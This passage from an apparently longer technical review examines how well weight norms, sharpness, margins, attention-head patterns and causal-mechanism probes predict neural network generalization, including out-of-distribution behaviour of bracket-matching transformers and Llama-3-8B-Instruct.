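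Martin and Mahoney conclude that AlphaHat corrects for Simpson's paradox and that this probably explains its success in earlier work. The reversal disappears in the SVHN networks. But AlphaHat's τ was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six CIFAR-10 groups and 0.70 in the sixth, whereas a good score would be negative. Changes in α and log₁₀ λmax may offset each other within those groups. For example, if α falls from 4 to 3 while log₁₀ λmax rises from 1.5 to 2, their product stays at 6.

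Training accuracy was a competitive baseline in some groups. In the deepest CIFAR-10 group, its τ with test accuracy was 0.60 in magnitude, compared with 0.51 for alpha. Networks that fit their training data better did worse on new images, the reverse of the usual relationship. Martin and Mahoney interpret this as a sign of overtraining.

### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

The measures so far are single numbers, most of them motivated by theory. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) instead trained a standard learning algorithm to predict test accuracy from a list of simple statistics. They trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers with 4,970 weights each, 30,000 on each of four datasets, using randomly chosen training settings. They fit the predictor on half of the classifiers from each dataset and tested it on the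 other half.

Their best predictor used seven statistics: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They calculated these separately for the connection weights and the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) in each of four layers, which gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers. The table shows the range of R² over the four datasets:

| Information given to the predictor | Count | R² |
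|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.015–0.035 |
| All training settings | 7 | 0.918–0.935 |
| Seven statistics of all weights together | 7 | 0.908–0.955 |
| Weight norms by layer | 8 | 0.960–0.983 |
| Every weight | 4,970 | 0.970–0.989 |
| Seven statistics by layer | 56 | 0.984–0.993 |

Eight norms were enough to predict accuracy well, even though the single weight norm had failed in Jiang and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the eight norms kept the layers separate. Another is that the algorithm could learn from 15,000 examples how the norms relate to accuracy, instead of assuming that a smaller norm is better. The training settings together also predicted accuracy very well, although the learning rate alone was almost useless.

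Unterthiner and colleagues also tested the settings and the full list of weights together. Adding the weights to the settings raised R² by 0.043 to 0.072, so the weights contained information that the settings did not. Adding the settings to the weights raised R² by 0.002 to 0.009. The paper describes this as no improvement, but R² rose on all four datasets.

High R² values in this collection are weak evidence that a measure predicts generalization. The networks were too small to overfit, so training and test accuracy were almost the same. Many networks had also learned nothing and guessed at chance level. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with two common optimizers, the largest bias in the last layer was above 0.1 in every successful network and below 0.1 in every network near chance. All biases start at zero, so a predictor could get much of its accuracy by detecting whether a network had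 learned anything.

The team's tests on other networks support this interpretation. A predictor fitted on one of the four datasets ranked networks trained on another with τ between 0.60 and 0.80. The team then applied a predictor based on the last layer to 216 much larger classifiers that could overfit. Its τ with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for three widths, while training accuracy reached 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64. The predictor also matched training accuracy slightly better than it matched test accuracy.

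More recent methods use specially designed networks to examine other networks, and researchers still compare them with Unterthiner and colleagues' statistics. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, introduced HiddenProbe, which runs a network on a set of learned inputs and analyzes the signals in every layer. They used it to rank small transformers by test accuracy:

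| Method | τ, handwritten digits | τ, news topics |
|---|---|---|
| Simple weight statistics | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Network outputs on learned inputs | 0.898 | 0.885 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 | 0.916 |

The simple statistics ordered 94% of the pairs correctly on digits and 92% on news. HiddenProbe was clearly better, at about 96% on both. Sarangi and colleagues didn't include training accuracy in this comparison, although it is an obvious baseline for any method that runs the network.

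Simple statistics about the sizes of a network's weights can show whether training succeeded, but they are much worse at showing what the network learned. *The Reference Matters* (2026) used nearly the same seven statistics to predict which of 100 classes had been in an image classifier's training data. Accuracy in four tests was 65.8%, 52.4%, 50.5% and 50.5%, where chance is 50%.

### Norms and unfamiliar data

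Norms are less reliable predictors of accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 3,000 networks on images, product reviews and sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Many of the image classifiers came from the 2020 competition. Spectral and Frobenius norms had near-zero or negative correlations with accuracy, both on OOD data and on data like the training set.

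Ng and colleagues didn't publish the figures for the norms or specify which direction counted as negative. A consistently negative correlation could still be useful for prediction, so the correlations close to zero are stronger evidence against the norms. Their own measure makes slightly altered copies of each test input and records how often the network gives the most common answer across those copies. It reached an average τ of 0.750 on OOD images. Unlike a norm, it requires OOD inputs, though not their correct answers. It also depends heavily on which alterations are used, since simple flips and crops gave a τ of only 0.202.

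*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. It compares five 124-million-weight models, each trained on a different kind of text. The correlation between weight norm and average accuracy on seven new tasks was 0.01. Epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure the training data contains, had a correlation of 0.88. With only five models, though, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, so weight norm could still be strongly related to accuracy in either direction.

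The largest recent comparison, *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), covers 116 pretrained models for text, images, proteins and other data. It uses statistics of the weights to predict how much accuracy each model loses on out-of-distribution data. When a single statistic was used for all the models, its absolute correlation with the drop in accuracy was only 0.245. Choosing the best statistic for each of 15 groups, divided by architecture and training method, raised the average correlation to 0.824. High values predicted a larger drop in some groups and a smaller drop in others, much as in the competition networks.

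Choosing a statistic separately for each group makes a high score easier to get by chance. The groups have between 5 and 16 models, and four of them have only five. A random ranking of five models has a 13% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. If the seven statistics on the team's final list were all random and independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them reached 0.8 in a given group of five.

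A fairer comparison uses the same predictor in every group. The best single weight statistic, the average stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm), had an average correlation of 0.724, compared with 0.686 for the number of weights in the model and 0.448 for alpha. Even when the statistic was chosen separately for each group, it did no better than the number of weights in six of the 15 groups. However, Bae and colleagues ran a more convincing test on new families of models for brain recordings, genomes and proteins. They recorded the statistic and the expected direction before measuring OOD accuracy, and the direction was correct every time.

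## Why a norm can change while the network's behavior does not

Different weights can compute exactly the same function, which is one reason norms are a poor way to compare separately trained networks. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input even if one has a norm a hundred times as large as the other's.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying its input by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10, and the next layer can cancel this by dividing by 10. The simplest example is f(x) = a · ReLU(wx):

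| w | a | f(3) | Weight norm | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 100 | 20,000 |

All three networks return x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The last column is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, for squared error on one training example with input 1 and answer 1. It equals 2(a² + w²), so rescaling changes this common measure of sharpness just as it changes the norm. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large unless it is already zero. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region doesn't help, because that region includes all the rescaled versions of the network and so has infinite volume at every minimum.

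Rescaling can't make the norm arbitrarily small. With the product aw fixed at 1, a² + w² is smallest when both weights are 1, and weight decay moves the network toward this balanced version. Networks trained for a long time with the same weight decay should therefore differ less in how their weights are scaled. This may partly explain why the norm predicts generalization better in grokking experiments than in comparisons across training settings.

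### Normalization layers and cross-entropy

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The weights and biases of the layer before it can therefore all be ten times larger or smaller without changing the network's output, even if no other layer compensates. This is probably why the total norm was only loosely related to grokking in the transformer with LayerNorm.

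The weights in an attention layer can also change without affecting its output. The layer compares positions in a text using the product of two matrices, called queries and keys, so the output stays the same if one is multiplied by 10 and the other divided by 10, or if any invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between them. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers has to account for these richer symmetries.

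The norm can still affect how such networks train. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, uses two known properties of networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights. The gradient is always at right angles to the weights, and multiplying the weights by ten divides the gradient by ten. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to the weights increases their norm. For example, a step of length 1 raises a norm of 10 to √101, or about 10.05. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the norm can therefore only grow, whatever the network is learning.

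Cross-entropy enlarges the weights because larger logits keep lowering the loss even after the network gets every training answer right. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking also relies on this effect. The norm can therefore keep growing until weight decay balances the growth, even if none of the network's answers change.

### Path norms that depend on the optimizer

The path norm is the usual way to correct for rescaling in ReLU networks. It multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up these products and takes the square root. In the one-neuron example it equals |aw|, which is 1 in every row of the table. It can be computed in a single forward pass by squaring every weight, setting every input to 1, adding up the outputs and taking the square root.

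Zhang and Louis chose the path norm as their main test case because it is such a strong candidate. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They changed only the optimizer or the learning rate:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
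| Adam | 0.01 | around 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

Test error barely differed between the three setups. This version of the path norm also divides by the square root of the number of training examples, which accounts for a 22-fold fall in each row, and the rest comes from the weights. Such large differences arise easily because the path norm multiplies weights across layers. In a plain 50-layer network, making the weights 32% larger in every layer makes the path norm about a million times larger.

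Whether a norm rises or falls can also depend on the learning rate or the optimizer. As Zhang and Louis mislabelled more of the training images, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. When they kept training after the network had fitted all its examples, the path norm slowly fell from about 500 with SGD but rose from about 0.01 to 1 with Adam. They suggest that Adam lets the logits keep growing. If so, the margin (the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit) should also have kept growing, and its inverse should have kept falling. But the inverse levelled off early with both optimizers, so growing logits are probably not the whole explanation.

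Zhang and Louis also measured instability across two datasets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They paired networks whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point and calculated how far apart each measure was within the pairs. Converted from logarithms, the typical ratios were:

| Measure | Typical ratio between networks with similar test error |
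|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

The million-fold shifts are therefore extreme cases. ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the paper's main example, had the highest path-norm ratio of the six combinations, at 4.8. Still, the path norm was slightly less stable than the ordinary weight norm, even though ReLU rescaling does not change the path norm.

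In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) extended the path norm to networks with pooling and skip connections (shortcuts past a layer), but not to networks with attention, so their version doesn't cover transformers. Their theoretical upper limit on the generalization error of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was about 30 orders of magnitude too high.

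### A steadier measure that misses the difficulty of the data

The PAC-Bayes measure in the table comes from a theory about networks with randomly perturbed weights. For n training examples, it is

√((‖W‖²/(4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10) / n)

where σ is the size of the perturbation and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The weight norm is part of the formula, but the measure was steadier than the norm itself. It has another weakness. Its curves for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were almost identical as the training set grew, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

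Zhang and Louis compare it with a bound that doesn't use the trained weights at all. The bound depends on P, the probability that a network with random weights classifies every training example correctly:

−ln(1 − error) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + s) / (n − 1)

Here s is a small constant that depends on how often the bound may fail. With 10,000 examples, P = e^(−1000) and s = 6, the error should be below 9.7%. Fewer random networks fit a harder dataset, so P is smaller and the bound is higher. This function-space bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the shape of their error curves. However, the team calculated it on two-class versions of the datasets, so the tasks were not quite the same.

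Another experiment allows a fairer comparison. They trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images, either unchanged or with randomly shuffled pixels that left almost nothing to learn:

| Images and optimizer | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 | 0.101 |
| Unchanged, Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.101 |
| Shuffled, SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 | 0.504 |
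| Shuffled, Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 | 0.504 |

With each optimizer, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure were lower for the network that had learned almost nothing, the opposite of what a complexity measure should show. Only the function-space bound rose with the error. Changing the optimizer also affected the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure far more than destroying the images did.

The function-space bound depends only on the data and the architecture, so it is the same for both optimizers and can't help someone choose between two trained networks of the same design. Zhang and Louis estimate P with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of very wide networks, and accept that this leaves out how training changes a network's internal features.

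### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a generalization measure to test its stability. Their recommendations and experiments amount to this procedure:

1. Keep the data and architecture fixed, change the learning rate or optimizer, and plot the measure beside the test error.
2. Pair networks with nearly equal test errors and calculate how much the measure differs within each pair. Subtract the typical difference between networks that differ only in their random seed.
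3. Check that the measure ranks datasets by difficulty, or that it rises as more training labels are wrong.
4. Continue training after the network has fitted all its examples, and check whether the measure keeps drifting.
5. Change the scale of the weights without changing the function, and check that the measure stays the same.

A network with normalization layers can provably follow two different training schedules and compute the same function at every step. One schedule keeps the learning rate fixed, while the other increases it exponentially and adjusts the weight decay, so the weights grow exponentially too. Growth of 0.1% per step would make them about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. In a small network trained on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude under such schedules, while test error barely changed. So although ReLU rescaling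 doesn't change the path norm, rescaling the weights in a network with normalization layers can.

This step provides the strongest evidence because the function provably stays the same. Networks with the same test error can compute different functions, as the bracket transformers did, so a measure that differs between them may reflect a real difference. A measure that keeps changing after the network has fit its training data isn't always at fault either. In Prakash and Martin's experiments, test accuracy collapsed long after training accuracy had reached 100%, and a useful measure should have changed. The number of weights passes every step except the third, but it can't distinguish between networks with the same architecture.

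### Dividing by the margin

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number increases or decreases the margin and the product of the layer norms by the same factor. The normalized margin is the ratio of the two, so it doesn't change just because training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights. Rescaling a whole layer also leaves it unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron can change it. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and all four weights are 1. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. Multiplying one hidden neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to about 10.1 without changing the network's output.

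In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested whether the normalized margin affects generalization by setting it directly. They gave every input the same length, used squared error to train the network toward a chosen margin, and reset each layer's norm after every step.

The first experiment compared two networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, one with true labels and one with random labels. Without a constraint on the norms, the true-label network had larger margins, normalized with spectral norms, and 81% test accuracy, compared with 8.3% for the random-label network. When the norms were constrained and the random-label network was trained toward a margin 100 times that of the true-label network, the order of the normalized margins reversed, but test accuracy was still 81% with true labels and 10% with random labels.

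In another experiment, two networks learned the same 500 images with the same target margin, and one of them also learned 1,000 randomly labelled images. Their normalized margins on the 500 shared images were similar, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. In a third experiment, which used no randomly labelled images, the team drew random weights until a network classified five images correctly, then trained a second network to give the same outputs on those images. At some widths, the two kinds of network had clearly different average test accuracy over 1,000 pairs.

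In more ordinary training, test accuracy was related to the normalized margin. Farhang and colleagues varied the initial weights, the target margin or the normalized margin in two-layer networks. When they plotted test accuracy against the normalized margin, the curves for the three experiments nearly coincided. Averaging the outputs of many small-margin networks worked about as well as using one large-margin network, which suggests that a small margin mainly makes predictions noisier. The normalized margin can therefore be useful for comparing similarly trained networks, but a large value does not guarantee generalization.

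### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

The sharpness measure in Jiang and colleagues' study avoids the rescaling problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. In the one-neuron example, the curvature adjusted this way is 4 in every row. This adaptive sharpness also handles normalization layers and the scaling of queries and keys. But with cross-entropy it falls toward zero as the logits grow, so some researchers divide each input's logits by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

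Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness with and without this correction. Adaptive sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with test error among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on an out-of-distribution test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

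Sharpness did better on older image classifiers, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Within such groups of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, it correlated strongly with test error. Across all the groups together, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, which sometimes had lower test error. But among fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, higher learning rates went with more errors on unfamiliar images. To be useful, sharpness would need to predict something that the learning rate doesn't.

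Newer flatness measures remove the symmetries more thoroughly. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measures flatness in the resulting space. If training is stable near a solution that fits all the data, the loss curvatures there sum to at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. This limit depends only on training settings, which fits the finding that sharpness tracks the learning rate. Removing the symmetries doesn't leave a single correct definition of flatness, because the value still depends on how distance is measured in the new space. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a distance based on changes in the network's predictions. Its measure predicted generalization well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the relationship was not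 consistent across learning rates.

Sharpness can also be combined with the norm. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that rescalings that lower one often raise the other. Combining them works for a network with normalization layers, where making the weights ten times as large multiplies the squared norm by 100 and divides the curvature by 100. In the one-neuron ReLU example, however, the norm and the curvature rise together, so combining them doesn't work.

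### Which internal measures depend on scale

The same two tests apply to measures from interpretability research. One is to rescale a single ReLU neuron and let the next layer compensate. The other is to rescale a whole layer just before LayerNorm. Neither changes the network's output, but many measures change:

| Measure | After rescaling one neuron | After rescaling a layer before LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
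| Weight norm | Changes | Changes |
| Normalized margin | Changes | Changes |
| Path norm | Same | Changes |
| Alpha or effective rank of a weight matrix | Changes | Same |
| Spectral entropy of activations | Changes | Same |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same |
| LLC, as defined in theory | Same | Same |
| Accuracy or restricted loss | Same | Same |

Shape measures are unaffected by rescaling only when the whole matrix changes by the same factor. A 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an effective rank of 2. Multiplying one row by 10 lowers this to 1.06, even if the next layer cancels the change. Spectral entropy has the same problem because making a neuron's activations ten times as large multiplies their variance by 100. These measures are safest for following a single run or comparing similarly trained networks, where large differences between neurons are less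 likely to come from rescaling alone.

In theory, rescaling does not change the LLC, because it multiplies all nearby volumes by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. Estimates of the LLC may still change, because the sampler uses the same step size for every weight. Steps that suit the first network in the opening table could be far too large for the second, where the curvature is 50 times as high.

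Accuracy and the restricted loss depend only on the network's outputs, so they stay the same when the norm changes but the outputs do not. Researchers can therefore use the restricted loss to detect the trigonometric algorithm in two networks with very different norms. Because it is a cross-entropy loss, it still changes when the logits grow, so comparing its exact value between networks requires some control for their confidence.

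## Predicting which rule a model applies to unfamiliar inputs

Measures based on a network's outputs avoid the rescaling problem, but outputs on familiar data can't distinguish networks that give the same answers there. The bracket transformers from the first section are an extreme case. All 270 were nearly perfect on in-distribution (ID) strings and differed only on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings such as ))((. Li and colleagues tested whether a network's internal signals on ID strings can predict which rule it applies to OOD strings, and compared those signals with a simple baseline, the training settings.

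### What the networks learned

The team trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks with different random seeds. The OOD test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In each string, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at some point when counted from the left, which only the nesting rule forbids. OOD accuracy is the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a network scores 0% if it always applies the counting rule and 100% if it always applies the nesting rule.

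Some networks followed neither rule. Eighteen of them accepted an OOD string whenever it began with an opening bracket, and so rejected about 55% of the OOD strings. They didn't do this on ID strings, where it would have meant wrongly accepting half of the strings they should reject. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay.

Depth strongly affected which rule the networks applied. Of the 66 networks that accepted every OOD string, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. No one-layer network learned nesting. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in networks with two. The number of heads had no significant effect.

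### Finding a hierarchical head from familiar strings

An attention head in a transformer layer combines signals from different positions in the input, giving each position a weight. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end marker, where the network gives its answer. They checked whether these weights separate "violations", positions where more brackets have closed than opened, from other positions.

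The string)() is an ID example that both rules reject. The attention weights here are made up:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Positions 3 and 5 are violations, and a threshold of 0.2 separates their weights from the others, so this head tracks violations on this string. It would also do so if the violations had the lowest weights instead of the highest. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the ID strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

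Adding one more opening bracket gives )()(, the example Li and colleagues use. The violations are in the same places, but the string now has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it and the nesting rule rejects it. Counting does not require the positions of violations. The prediction is therefore that a network with at least one hierarchical head will apply the nesting rule to out-of-distribution strings.

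Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most OOD strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most OOD strings had such a head. The others may check nesting by a different method, since earlier work showed that a transformer can do so with nearly equal attention weights. Searching for the heads on OOD strings instead of ID strings lowered the two figures to 94% and 53%.

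### Why the training settings win one test and lose the other

Li and colleagues then compared three ways to predict whether a network belongs to the nesting group. One was the hierarchical-head rule. Another was a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, which they gave 15 numbers about attention on ID strings, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The baseline was a logistic regression on depth, number of heads and weight decay. These are the AUROCs:

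| Predictor | Random split | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the random splits, they fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, and repeated this 50 times. For the held-out test, they set aside all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, fitted the predictors on the rest, and calculated the AUROC on those 30.

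A small example explains the reversal. Suppose that 9 of 10 networks nest in setting A and 1 of 10 in setting B. A predictor that knows only the setting gives every network in A a higher score than every network in B. Of the 100 pairs of a nesting and a non-nesting network, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and 18 are ties because both networks come from the same setting. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. But if the test includes only networks from A, they all have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

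In the held-out test, all 30 networks also share a depth and a weight decay, so the regression can tell them apart only by their number of heads, which barely matters. A score near 0.5 was almost guaranteed, so the 0.54 doesn't show that the relationship between settings and rules breaks down in new settings. One way to test that would be to predict what share of the networks in a new setting will learn nesting. The baseline might well do badly at this too, because weight decay has opposite effects at different depths.

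The held-out test is better evidence about the attention measures. Since the settings can't separate the 30 networks, a score of 0.73 or 0.75 means that attention patterns partly predict which random seeds lead to nesting. Both scores come from only six combinations of depth and weight decay, because the other three, which had one layer, produced no nesting networks to rank.

The one-layer networks also help explain why the attention measures score higher on random splits. These networks make up a third of the population, never learn nesting and never have a hierarchical head, so the head rule classifies them all correctly. The held-out test doesn't include them.

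Li and colleagues compared networks with and without hierarchical heads at the same depth and weight decay. For every combination of these settings where OOD accuracy ranged from below 50% to above it, the median network without such a head did no better than the bottom quarter of networks with one. They didn't report a predictor that combines attention with the settings, which would directly measure how much attention adds to predictions from the settings alone.

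The 15 attention statistics did slightly better than the head rule in both tests, although none of them is based on nesting or violations. The idea of a hierarchical head makes the prediction easier to understand, but it wasn't needed to reach this accuracy.

Weight norm was not among the reported baselines. It would have been a useful addition because, unlike the training settings, it can differ between random seeds. It could therefore have scored above chance in the held-out test, and computing it takes much less work than classifying attention heads.

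### A second test with English questions

A 2026 revision of the paper adds a task in which transformers turn English statements into questions, much like the task on which Murty and colleagues measured tree-structuredness. The first-auxiliary rule and the grammatical rule produce the same question from a training sentence such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but different questions from an OOD sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

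The team analyzed 79 six-layer networks, each with about 19 million weights. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not have predicted differences in how they generalized. All were perfect on in-distribution (ID) sentences. The team searched the first three layers for an attention head that, just before the question begins, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences.

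Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76% followed the grammatical rule on OOD sentences, and these networks made up 85% of all that followed it. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule, so always guessing "grammatical" would be right 67% of the time. About 8 (40%) of the 20 networks without the head followed the rule. The head is informative, but much less so than the 96% in the bracket task might suggest.

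On held-out networks, the AUROC was 0.76 for the head and 0.72 for the same kind of attention statistics as before. Both are close to the held-out scores in the bracket task, which also compared networks with nearly identical settings.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

A hierarchical head might predict nesting because the network uses the head to nest. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling part of a network and measuring what changes). They made all the attention weights in each head equal, so that no head could track violations.

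The effect depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives the most weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. All OOD strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ends at a violation, and a head that stays sign-matching on them gives more weight to positions that are not violations. Of the bracket networks with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

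Ablation lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help the network nest, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads also predict nesting, but they seem to make the network worse at it. Both effects also appeared when the team ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern instead of equal weights.

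However, this result comes from sorting the heads by their behavior on OOD strings, while the predictions used ID strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings became violation-detecting on OOD strings. When the team sorted heads by their ID behavior, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. So the heads that suppress nesting are not quite the same as the heads that predict it from ID strings, and identifying the suppressing heads requires OOD strings.

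An ablation test on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this. Making the attention weights equal lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the change in a network's ID accuracy correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change in its OOD accuracy. The team suggests that networks contain backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings.

In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy perfect. At least by this test, those heads neither support nor suppress the grammatical rule.

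### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used signals with a demonstrated causal role. They studied one language model at a time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its answers would be correct, rather than comparing many networks.

Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. In one of the five tasks, the model names the country a city is in. They first use prompts that the model answers correctly to find the part of its internal signals that carries the country. Suppose the model then answers "Peru" to a new prompt about Lima. They copy the country signal from that run into an earlier run about Oslo. If the Oslo run now also gives "Peru", the country signal accounts for the answer. They repeat this with several earlier runs, and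 the more of them that give "Peru", the more likely they consider that answer to be correct for Lima.

The two main baselines were the model's confidence and a probe. Confidence is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The standard probe uses the signals at the last word or symbol of the prompt.

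To create OOD prompts, the team changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. These are AUROCs for four of the ten changes, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

| Task and change | Confidence | Standard probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears only once? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
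| Multiple-choice exam, extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier baselines. Its advantage was large where they knew the model's method well, such as in the price and name tasks. It was small for the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. On unchanged exam questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 compared with 0.785).

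In the city task, the team varied the size of the shift. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country, and some countries confused the model more than others:

| Example cities from | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.941 |
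| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With the Vietnamese examples, confidence did just as well with far less computation, because it doesn't require extra runs of the model. Confidence became less accurate only when the model began to make many more mistakes. One possible reason is that two examples from Suriname lead the model to repeat "Suriname" confidently. The signal for Lima's country would probably still encode "Peru", so copying it into another run would show the mismatch. The team chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so their averages describe the conditions in which confidence is weakest.

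Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in both its procedure and the signals it uses, so a fairer test of whether causal signals matter is to train the same kind of probe on different signals. Averaged over the ten changes, a probe on signals with a known causal role had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a probe on background signals. Causal signals are therefore usually the better choice, but they did worse on three of the ten changes, including a rewording of the name task, where their AUROC was 0.665 and that of the background signals was 0.749.

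The method is also hard to start using. Unlike confidence, it requires someone to already know roughly how the model solves the task and to find where the model represents the key quantity.

### Accuracy on familiar data as a predictor

The simplest predictor of OOD accuracy is ID accuracy. It was useless for the bracket transformers because it barely varied between them, but in most collections of models it varies a great deal.

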